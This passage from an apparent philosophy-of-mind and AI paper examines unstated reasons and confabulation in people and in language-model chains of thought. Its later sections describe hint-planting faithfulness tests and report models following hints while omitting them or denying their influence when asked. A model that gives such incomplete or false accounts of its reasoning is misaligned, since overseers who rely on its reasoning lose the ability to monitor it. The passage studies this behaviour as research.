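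A follower of Korsgaard could say that Huck gave way to a feeling and so didn't act for a reason. That is hard to accept if his feeling responds to Jim's danger and to what Jim has done for him. She could instead loosen the requirement. Silverstein notes that taking something to be a reason might require only that it seem to be one, not that the agent believe it is. Jim's danger might seem to Huck to count in favour of lying even while he judges that it doesn't, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. This version fits the case well, but we could no longer assume that an agent would list the consideration if asked for his reasons.

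Emotion can also produce intentional actions with no hidden reason behind them, which Rosalind Hursthouse called arational actions. Examples in Scarantino and Nielsen's *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* include kicking a table out of anger and gouging the eyes out of someone's picture out of hatred. Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* gives Hursthouse's three conditions: the action is intentional, the agent doesn't do it for a reason, and she wouldn't have done it if she weren't in the grip of an emotion. Hursthouse thinks the belief-desire model can explain such actions only by adding an absurd belief, such as that gouging the picture will hurt the person in it.

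A defender could suggest a less absurd pair, such as the woman's desire to damage the picture and her belief that gouging it will do so. Scarantino and Nielsen argue that such pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. Even if they are wrong, the proposed desire shows little about what favours the action. Huck and the woman both act from feeling and without reflection, but only Huck, through his feeling, responds to a reason. Jim's danger counts in favour of Huck's lie, whereas nothing about the picture seems to count in favour of gouging it.

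In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill considers much less emotional actions. Someone sees that the last bus is about to leave and starts running. Her reason might be that she could reach it in time, or that the driver might see her and wait. Most likely she feels only dismay and has no view about why running is a good idea. Even so, there could be a particular consideration without which she wouldn't have run.

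Butterfill distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from actions that happen because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Infants, dogs, rats and the runner all act in the first way. He reserves "done for reasons" for actions of the second kind but agrees that there are reasons for which the runner runs, so his disagreement with Arpaly and Schroeder is partly about words.

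Butterfill also asks what makes one consideration rather than another the reason for an action. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason could be that she likes lilies, or that she likes being given any flowers. What Butterfill calls a Mentalist says that Ashwin's state of mind determines which it is. A Teleologist says that the function of the action does. On one version of this second view, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if similar purchases cheered people up in the past because they liked lilies, and that success explains why he buys them now.

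The Teleologist's account suits unreflective action because it doesn't depend on what the agent thinks about his reasons, but it may count too many things as reasons. If most of the correct answers in a model's training had been labelled B, training would have rewarded a tendency to choose B, and that tendency would have a history of success like that of Ashwin's purchases. The Teleologist would then have to count "B is usually right" as the model's reason for an answer, even though the tendency may be only a habit of producing a letter.

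### Valuing with and without endorsement

The runner wants to catch her bus, but it would be odd to say that she is acting on her values. Huck does seem to be acting on his values, though whether he is depends on what valuing is.

Gary Watson distinguishes what a person wants from what she judges good, and he ties valuing to the judgement. Harry Frankfurt focuses on which desire she wants to be moved by when she acts. He calls this kind of wanting a higher-order volition, and it need not rest on a judgement about what is good. Silverstein reports that Frankfurt also thinks people can make decisions without engaging their reason at all. Ally, in *Action, Reason and Will*, describes Michael Bratman's planning theory as an extension of the desire-belief model. The theory adds intentions that serve as parts of coordinating plans. For Bratman, valuing honesty is roughly having a policy of giving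 it weight when deliberating.

On all of these accounts, Huck's lie doesn't express what he values. He judges it wrong, he would rather be free of the sympathy that moved him, and he has no policy of counting Jim's freedom in favour of anything. Arpaly and Schroeder object that such accounts identify a person with a "Real Self" of reflective reason or higher-order volitions, and so cannot explain why Huck deserves praise. They propose that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action fit into the whole personality. A desire fits well if it is deeply held and doesn't conflict with other deeply held desires or beliefs. By this standard, how much praise Huck deserves depends partly on how deeply he holds the slaveholders' morality, since his concern for Jim conflicts with it.

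Agnieszka Jaworska bases caring on emotion. A person who cares about someone is happy when things go well for him, afraid when he is in danger and sad when he is hurt, and these responses form a coherent pattern over time. Caring doesn't require her to judge that he matters or to endorse her own feelings. Jaworska argues that small children can care in this way long before they can assess their own motives. If caring is a form of valuing, Huck values Jim, whatever Huck thinks he ought to do.

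In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) distinguish a surface-account of valuing from a layer-account. On the surface-account, valuing something means having enough of the characteristic dispositions in behaviour, emotion and deliberation. On the layer-account, it means having a mental state that represents the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are only effects of that state. They give the example of Barak, who becomes so depressed that he stops working through tensions with his partner Abby, hardly reacts to her good and bad news, and no longer gives her needs any special weight. When asked, he sincerely says that he values the relationship. His answer is wrong on the surface-account, but on the layer-account it may be right, and it is evidence that he does value the relationship.

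Barak states a value that hardly shows in what he does. An observer who relied only on what people say would be wrong about at least Huck, who would deny a value that his actions show. The layer-account doesn't help her, because the state that represents Jim as valuable need not be conscious or available for Huck to report. Dispositional accounts have the advantage of clearly identifying the evidence as how someone acts, feels and weighs things in many different situations.

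### Values in the choice of a question

Values can also influence a person before she starts weighing her options. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her conscious views, feelings and choices are now secular. But she still divides her days at sunset and sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week, and when she plans lunch she asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her former life, because those values still shape how she divides up the possibilities.

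She makes the point precise with reinforcement learning. In that framework, an agent in state $S_t$ chooses an act $A_t$, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and moves to a new state. A standard algorithm called Q-learning keeps a running estimate *Q* of how good each act is in each state, and updates it after every choice:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(S_t,A_t) = Q_{\text{old}}(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q_{\text{old}}(S_{t+1},a) - Q_{\text{old}}(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

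The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The formula assigns values only to the states and acts that the agent distinguishes, so the agent must already have a way of dividing up the possibilities, which Aronowitz calls the state space.

The division can change a choice even when all the rewards stay the same. Suppose Masha has tried four dishes equally often and enjoyed them to the following degrees.

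| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Dairy | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | |

Lunch leads to no later rewards, so that term drops out and each estimate settles near the average reward for its category. If she first asks "meat or dairy?", she chooses dairy, estimated at 6 against 5 for meat, and then picks the best dairy dish, the mild one, which she rates at 7. If she first asks "spicy or mild?", she chooses spicy, estimated at 7 against 4 for mild, and then picks the spicy meat dish, which she rates at 9. An observer would therefore need to know which question she asks first, as well as her ratings, to predict her lunch.

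Masha may still value the religious law, or she may only have a habit that the value left behind. A division of possibilities can change someone's choices without reflecting a value, because geography, the layout of buildings and error also shape how people divide possibilities, as Aronowitz says. Aronowitz's better evidence is that Masha's divisions follow the law in detail, down to when a day begins. A critic can reply that they follow what Masha used to value. Aronowitz limits her claim to agents like humans, who can't consider every possibility separately. An ideal agent could compare all four dishes at once, so the order of the questions would make no difference.

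The student who asked about traffic gave the model four options but no considerations for comparing them. The model's argument for the road charge compares the options on cost and how quickly they would work, but leaves out who can afford to pay. If every line of the argument is true and relevant, a reader checking it line by line would find nothing wrong, even though considering who can afford the charge might have led to a different answer.

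### Reasons that outrun words

Masha could state the dietary law if she noticed its influence. Ebels-Duggan (2017) argues in *Beyond Words* that there are good reasons no one can state in full. She compares two students who both believe, correctly, that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorized a list of great writers, and the other has read the plays and come to appreciate them. The second student has better grounds but can't give a complete account of them. If a complete account were possible, Ebels-Duggan argues, an expert teacher could supply one, and a student who accepted it would have everything that reading the plays provides.

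Ebels-Duggan applies the same idea to loving a person. Nobody comes to love someone by accepting a list of his admirable qualities, but she argues that love still involves awareness of the other person's value. She thinks it makes sense to ask a lover what she sees in him, even if her answer is bound to fall short. Some philosophers instead infer from the inadequacy of such lists that love has no reasons and just happens to people.

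She argues that because a report can't produce appreciation, it must leave out some of the reasons. That may not follow, since a description of a chess position can be complete and a beginner can accept every word of it without seeing why White is winning. The teacher's account of Shakespeare may also be complete, even if the student can't grasp its force. On either view, someone can have good reasons without being able to convey them, and that inability isn't a sign of insincerity or rationalization.

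Anyone can claim to have reasons they can't put into words. The second student's claim is credible because his appreciation shows elsewhere. For example, he can tell a strong scene from a weak one, and he notices when a production cuts the wrong lines.

### Is it only a tacit desire?

A defender of the belief-desire model can accept most of these cases and still deny that they require anything new. Huck wants Jim to be safe and the teacher wants her shy pupils to do well, and these desires can affect what they do even if they don't notice them.

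Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* provides the best basis for this reply, because it treats an intrinsic desire as a brain state that affects feelings, attention and learning as well as action. According to a review of the book, they identify desire with the workings of the brain's reward system and regard neither an urge to act nor pleasure as essential to it. One such state could explain what Huck notices about Jim, how he feels about him and why he lies, which is most of what non-reflective valuing is supposed to explain.

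The strength of the reply depends on what "desire" means. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* distinguishes a weak sense, in which most people want to go to the dentist, from a stronger sense that involves preference and pleasure. In the weak sense, a person wants to do whatever she does intentionally, so saying that Huck acted on a desire is safe but explains very little. In the stronger sense, the claim is informative but might be false.

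Desire may also be more than one kind of thing. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes affective desires from goal states, which many philosophers confuse with them, and thinks the standard model overlooks how often pleasure and displeasure affect decisions. The reviewer suspects that some desires come from judgements about what is best rather than from the reward system, since people can use self-control to resist what they find most rewarding.

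Even if the defender is right that a tacit desire lies behind every case of non-reflective valuing, that desire need not be the agent's reason. Schlosser discusses a version of the belief-desire model, due to Mark Schroeder, in which desires are only background conditions, not reasons. On this version, Huck's reason for lying is that Jim would otherwise go back to slavery, and Huck's desire explains why this fact matters to him.

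The reply therefore makes little difference to how we read stated reasoning. Jim's danger moved Huck to lie, though it wasn't a premise in any argument for lying that he accepted. A tacit desire may explain why the danger moved him, but that doesn't make the danger a premise in such an argument.

Masha is a harder case for the tacit-desire view. Her feelings, speech and choices are secular, and she may find nothing rewarding in keeping meat and dairy apart. If Aronowitz is right that she still values the distinction, some values are not even tacit desires. The view's best defense is to deny that Masha values the distinction and to call her question a habit.

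### Why no argument can state everything it relies on

An argument also depends on things that are neither desires nor premises. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises and refuses to draw the conclusion. With the traffic example, it would accept these:

- (P) A charge raises the cost of every trip.
- (If P then Q) If a charge raises the cost of every trip, it will reduce traffic.

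Achilles tells the tortoise that it must now accept Q, the claim that a charge will reduce traffic. The tortoise asks him to write down what he just relied on, so he adds a third premise: if P is true, and if P then Q is true, then Q is true. The tortoise accepts that too but still declines to accept Q. Achilles needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to Q, then a fifth, and he never reaches the conclusion.

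The usual moral is that a rule of inference has a different role from a premise. Silverstein notes that accepting the rule causes no problem until the tortoise treats it as one more premise. Believing the rule might be a background condition for applying it rather than another premise, although he adds that philosophers have doubts about this distinction too.

Paul Boghossian's "taking condition" raises the same issue. As Nakane presents it, someone who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it, and must draw it because she takes them to. The condition rightly excludes a person who believes P and believes that if P then Q, but finds Q popping into her head for some unrelated reason. But if her taking the premises to support Q were itself a premise, she would also have to take the enlarged set of premises to support Q, and so on without end, as with the tortoise. So taking premises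 to support a conclusion must be something other than accepting another premise.

It probably isn't a conscious judgement about whether the evidence supports an answer either. Melis and Blakey discuss a puzzle in which a runner passes the person in second place, and people have to say what place she is in now. Most people have to resist the temptation to answer "first" to get it right. They can work out the answer by thinking about who is ahead of whom, without asking whether their evidence supports "second".

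Carroll's regress shows that however many rules Achilles writes down, the step to the conclusion relies on something he hasn't used as a premise, even though he can state any particular rule. No chain of thought can state everything it relies on, so leaving out the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q isn't concealment. The completeness requirement of Barez and colleagues, that the reasoning disclose every critical cause, must therefore exempt such rules without also excusing a failure to mention the professor.

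### Conditions for an unstated reason

Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it applies to beliefs too. In an example from *Basing as Conjuring* (2015), So-Hyun has two reasons to believe that a dog is a Chinese Crested: a friend told her so, and the dog looks like one. But she may hold the belief for only one of them. A reason that someone leaves unstated counts as their reason only if it actually led to the belief or action.

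A consideration is an unstated reason for an output if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. If true, it would count in favour of the output by some aim or value that the agent has.
2. The agent's information about it made the output more likely.
3. It had this influence because of the support it gives. Its influence changes when the support changes, and persists through changes that leave the support alone.
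4. The stated reasoning nowhere uses it as a premise, even if the text mentions it.
5. Someone could accept every stated premise, follow every step and still reject the consideration without making a mistake in reasoning.

The third condition excludes mere triggers. The fire alarm gives the frightened man a reason to leave the building and causes him to leave. But he would run just as fast if a notice beside the alarm announced a test, so its effect doesn't depend on its being a reason to leave. A researcher could check for a trigger by varying the traffic question. If the professor's view influences the model as expert evidence, a professor of transport should sway it more than a professor of music, and calling the charge "the second option" instead of "B" should make little difference. If the model is responding only to the letter, changing the professor's subject won't affect its answer,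 but removing the letter will.

The same variations help show which aim the model is acting on. A model that aims to please the student would follow a music professor she admires as readily as a transport professor. Given that aim, the music professor's view is still a reason to answer B, although it is poor evidence that B is correct. The first condition deliberately allows such reasons, because readers need to know about them at least as much as they need to know about evidence for the answer.

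The fifth condition excludes ordinary background rules. Nobody can follow the argument from P and "if P then Q" to Q while rejecting the rule that connects them. But a reader can accept everything the model wrote about the road charge, follow its reasoning and still think that fairness matters more than quick results. If the model chose B over A because it gave priority to quick results, that priority is an unstated reason, provided it also meets the other conditions. Not every unstated reason is worth a reader's concern. The assumption that drivers would rather not pay is also one, but readers will supply it for themselves.

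A single transcript can't show that the second and third conditions hold, and neither can the agent's own account, since people are often wrong about what influenced them.

Suppose Masha plans a dairy lunch because she asked her old question first. The dietary law shapes that plan, and its influence might well follow the law's content, so that she would sort an unfamiliar food by whether the law counts it as dairy. But it is unclear whether her case meets the first condition, that the law still favours something by a value she has. If her values include only what she endorses, it doesn't. Aronowitz would say that it does, and that the value now lies in the question she asks about lunch.

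## How well people report their own reasons

Much of the evidence that people misjudge what influenced them goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

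In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt a particular answer to a later question. The pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About half the students who gave an intended answer would probably have given it anyway, so those students' explanations may have been right.

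People also reported influences that didn't exist. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, though it had no detectable effect. Wilson et al. later found both kinds of error in four more experiments.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have been the cause in the stocking study. Shoppers may have judged the pairs one at a time from left to right and been influenced by the order in which they saw them. If so, they could truthfully deny that a pair's place on the table had influenced them. But the pairs were identical, so a shopper who said that hers had the better knit was still missing an important part of why she chose it. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in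 general.

### Explaining oneself by common theories

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people make these errors because they infer the causes of their behaviour instead of observing them. People judge what would plausibly have made them act as they did, using theories about behaviour that they share with everyone around them. For example, someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked only that her worst enemies weren't there.

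If this is right, people should be accurate whenever the real cause is a plausible one, and outsiders should be just as accurate. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. They had women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant in four respects and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who hadn't seen the application guessed how such details would affect people. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

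| Judgement | Women's reports and the true effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where common opinion about what matters is clear, but the observers also guessed correctly, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

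The correlations are less decisive than they look. Each compares averages over many women and covers only five details, so it could easily miss individual women who knew what had swayed them. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own mental processes. The women's agreement with observers is also weak evidence that both groups were guessing, since a driver who remembers stopping because the light turned red will give the same explanation as a bystander who infers it.

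Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies do support their claim that people asked about an influence seconds or minutes later often get it wrong. Nisbett and Wilson don't claim that people could never report their mental processes accurately.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

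Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe how this debate stalled. One reviewer had judged the original claim "at present untestable", and nobody could say what a genuine report of one's reasons would look like. Their method avoids part of this problem by getting people to explain a choice they never made.

In the first of these experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches they later said they had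 noticed, the total was no more than 26%. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

People miss switches in tastes and smells as well as in photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched the jams and teas people had chosen, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switches but were too embarrassed to say so.

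People explained the switched choices as fluently as their real ones, and raters who didn't know which explanations were which found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants cited a feature that only the face they hadn't chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so it can't have caused their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph now in front of them looked solemn. At least some of these participants therefore remembered something about their real choice.

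The experiment shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be wrong about the choice it is supposed to explain, and that listeners can't identify such an explanation by how it sounds. It doesn't establish the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, in which made-up explanations are the norm and truthful ones are the exception. Many explanations were about nice eyes or a nice nose, which could apply to either face. A participant may also have heard "why did you choose her?" as "what do you like about her?" and answered honestly about the photograph they were holding.

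### Confabulation, lies and incomplete reports

To confabulate is to sincerely give a made-up explanation without realizing that it fills a gap in what one knows. Suppose a student in the word-pair study says that she answered "Tide" because her mother uses it. The same words could be a lie, if she remembers that "ocean-moon" brought the answer to mind and hides this. They could be true but incomplete, if her mother's habit and the word pair both influenced her. Or they could be a confabulation, if her mother's habit had nothing to do with her answer and she has mistaken a plausible guess for a memory.

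A confabulated explanation can also be faithful by luck, as Nisbett and Wilson think most correct explanations are.

Sometimes people can't find any explanation. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described interviews about harmless but offensive acts. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and are glad they did it. Most participants said this was wrong. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out their reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child, many dropped the reasons but kept the judgement. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that intuition produces moral judgements and reasoning mostly defends them.

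Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that the participants did have reasons. Many didn't believe the act would be harmless, and others thought incest was wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounding remained. In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that endorsing a reason when a researcher offers it doesn't show that the judgement was based on it. They also checked whether participants had mentioned the reason themselves and whether they applied it to other risky acts. Few did both, and dumbfounding reappeared.

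Consistency is the better of these two tests. Someone can act for a reason she never mentions, like the teacher who gives shy pupils more time. But if a fear of harm led someone to condemn the siblings, it should also affect her views of other acts she thinks equally risky, unless she can point to a difference.

### When verbal reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, give the best-developed defence of asking people about their thinking. They argue that people can reliably report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. A person thinking aloud while solving a puzzle only has to voice what is already on her mind, but if she has to explain her motives afterwards, she may need information she never attended to and so have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon believe such inferences account for the inaccurate reports in other research.

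They support this with experiments in which people learned to give certain responses because the experimenter rewarded them. In many early studies, people seemed to learn without knowing what the experimenter was rewarding, but the researchers had often asked only vague questions, such as what the experiment was about. In a later study, participants wrote down their thoughts as they went along, and their responses changed on the trial when they first wrote down the correct rule.

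People thinking aloud still say little about steps that practice has made automatic, and they say less when a task is demanding. Ericsson and Simon reply that an omission doesn't discredit what a report contains. That is a good defence of reports as evidence, but it helps little in identifying values that people act on without attending to them. If the teacher thought aloud during a lesson, she might describe every question she asked but never mention that the pupils she waited for were shy.

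People can also be wrong about a cause but right about what they value. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics discussing the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is the proper object of introspection. A shopper might accurately report that she was looking for sheer stockings without knowing why the right-most pair seemed the sheerest. Her report would then be a good guide to her other choices, though a poor one to that choice. Researchers could check this by offering her stockings that really differ in sheerness and seeing whether she picks the sheerest pair wherever it is placed. The check is necessary because, as in choice blindness, people may invent a preference to fit whatever they are holding.

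### When rationalization is useful

In "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that the reasons people make up for their actions can be useful even if they didn't cause those actions. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, not from calculation based on beliefs and desires. These tendencies often contain useful information, because evolution, personal experience or other people's experience has shaped them, but people can't reason with them directly. A person who works out what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, can use that information in planning.

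Suppose a cook throws away the water she soaked her beans in, only because her mother did. When a guest asks why, she says the water must contain something that upsets the stomach. That wasn't her reason, but if the custom lasted because it prevented stomach aches, her new belief may be true. She can then apply it to a bean her mother never cooked, and it may also be her real reason the next time she throws the water away.

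The benefit depends on where the tendency came from. A shopper who rationalizes the effect of position will come to believe that identical stockings differ in quality. Someone who rationalizes a cruel custom they follow out of habit will then have arguments for it too. Cushman's argument therefore supports examining rationalizations as possible discoveries about the world or one's values, but not reading them as reports of what caused the original action.

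### How far the comparison with language models holds

Nisbett and Wilson's account of plausible explanations applies well to language models, which learn common theories of behaviour from human writing. Their comparison with observers is also useful. If a second model that saw only the traffic question and the answer B would write the same argument for a road charge, the argument's plausibility is not evidence that the first model reported what influenced it.

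Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that when language models chose settings for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, they often chose settings that worked but gave coherent, incorrect explanations of why they worked. However, a model could be wrong about a compiler and still accurately state the belief it acted on.

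The main difference between the shoppers' explanations and a chain of thought is timing. The shoppers explained their choices after making them, so their explanations can't have affected those choices. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, which makes it more like thinking aloud. But Ericsson and Simon's reason for trusting people who think aloud doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on how human attention and short-term memory work. A chain of thought can affect the answer more than a person's spoken commentary usually affects theirs, and still leave out an important influence such as the professor's remark.

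People can still rationalize when they reason before answering. *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity* (Byrd, 2022) reviews studies in which people who scored higher on tests of reflection were better at recognizing fake news, and others in which they showed more political bias when interpreting evidence about gun control. A model that already leans towards an answer could likewise use its chain of thought to build a case for it.

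The human studies apply more closely when someone asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, as researchers sometimes do after planting a hint. The model can then give a plausible explanation that had no part in causing the answer.

Cushman's argument applies only in part to language models. A person who rationalizes may keep her new belief for years. If a model defends a choice by saying that quick results matter most, that principle can guide its later answers only while the text remains available to it, unless someone saves the text for later use or trains a model on it.

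## Testing whether models mention a planted hint

Nisbett and Wilson could argue that position had influenced their shoppers because they had laid out the stockings themselves and knew the pairs were identical. The hint test applies the same idea to language models. A researcher adds a clue to a question, such as the student's remark that her professor favours B, checks whether it changes the model's answer, and then looks for a mention of the clue in the chain of thought.

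### The steps of the test

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question without a hint and records the model's answer, which is the baseline.
2. She adds a hint that points to a different option and asks again.
3. She keeps only the runs in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. A classifier, which can be a list of phrases or another language model, decides whether each of those chains of thought mentions the hint.
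5. She corrects for runs that would have switched anyway, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, write out the score. In simplified notation it is

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{m}{s},\ 1\right)$$

where *s* is the number of runs that switched to the hinted option, *m* is the number of those that mention the hint, and α is the estimated share of the switches that the hint caused. To estimate α, researchers assume that chance switches spread evenly over the options. With four options, a model that abandons its baseline answer can move to the hinted option or to either of two others. If *o* runs moved to one of those two others, then about *o*/2 runs should have moved to the hinted option by chance, so

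$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{o}{2s}$$

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 questions. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of them and to another option on 80. About 40 of the 200 switches were then due to chance, so α is 160/200, or 0.8. If 48 of the 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the uncorrected rate is 24% and the score is 0.24/0.8, or 30%. This equals the 48 mentions divided by the 160 switches the hint caused, so the correction also assumes that runs which switched by chance never mention the hint.

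The test ignores runs in which the model kept its baseline answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept a correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67–76% of cases, and often didn't mention the hint in those cases either. These omissions are less worrying, because a hint that didn't affect the answer doesn't belong in an explanation of it. But a hint can also make a model more likely to give an answer it would probably have given anyway, and the test can't detect this effect.

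### Where the test came from

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and three colleagues. In one experiment, they put worked examples in the prompt and reordered the examples' options so that the correct answer was always A. Models then tended to answer A to the next question, even when it was wrong. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. The chains of thought gave reasons for the wrong answers, sometimes by exploiting an ambiguity in the question, and didn't mention the pattern.

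Turpin and his colleagues chose features that a model was unlikely to mention, so they could detect unfaithful explanations mostly by comparing answers. In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a post about the paper, Turpin says that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model that mentions the planted feature may still leave out other causes of its answer.

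In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint:

- an opinion about the answer, from the user or a professor;
- an earlier answer that the researchers had put in the model's mouth;
- a black square beside the correct option in each worked example, and then beside the hinted option;
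- metadata attached to the question that listed an answer;
- a piece of leaked grading code that accepted only one option;
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports two further findings from the same work. When reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more, they mentioned this in under 2% of cases. Chains of thought that left out the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it.

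### Twelve open-weight models

Young ran the test on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 exam-style questions from two datasets, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Among the runs where the model switched its answer, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged the hint better than its size did.

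These rates are mostly much higher than Chen's. DeepSeek-R1 is in both studies, and Young's rate for it is 74.8%, nearly double Chen's 39%. A difference between models can't explain that gap unless the studies used different versions of R1, which is possible. The studies used different prompts and classifiers.

### Asking the model afterwards

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of 1,908 runs. Mehta then asked them whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning. They reported noticing one in 99.4% of the runs. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

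That conclusion is too strong. The 20.7% covers all the runs, including those in which the hint had no visible effect. In one of Mehta's examples, a tag in the question gives "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains that GDP stands for gross domestic product, gives that answer and doesn't mention the tag. Its explanation doesn't seem to leave out any cause of the answer. The replies to the later question are also weak evidence about what the model noticed at first, because the model can still read the hint when it replies. Mehta accepts that asking about hints may have produced some of the yeses.

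The runs in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it are more informative. Of the 382 in the main experiment, Mehta counts 317 as denying the hint when asked and 65 as admitting it. Since the model confirmed noticing a hint in nearly every reply, in most of the 317 it presumably admitted noticing the hint but denied being influenced by it, like the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice. However, Mehta counts any choice of the hinted option as following the hint, without comparing it with an unhinted answer. In some of these runs, the model may have made an ordinary mistake that happened to match the hint, in which case its denial would be true.

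Mehta also told models to look for hints and report them. They did so in every run of the main experiment, but Mehta's classifier also counted a report in 68.2% of 220 runs that contained no hint. Some of these false reports may have come from the classifier itself, which searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and so could have counted "I see no hints here" as a report. In a separate comparison, models chose the hinted wrong option in 53.2% of runs with the instruction and 29.5% without it, although Mehta didn't use matched questions for the two conditions. Telling models only that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they mentioned hints.

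### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The choice of classifier can greatly change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched runs. The first searched for 38 phrase patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4% of the runs as acknowledging the hint. The second used the same patterns, then had a panel of three language models vote on the runs that matched none of them, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, which gave a rate of 69.7%.

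The gap between the last two classifiers depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| Kind of hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

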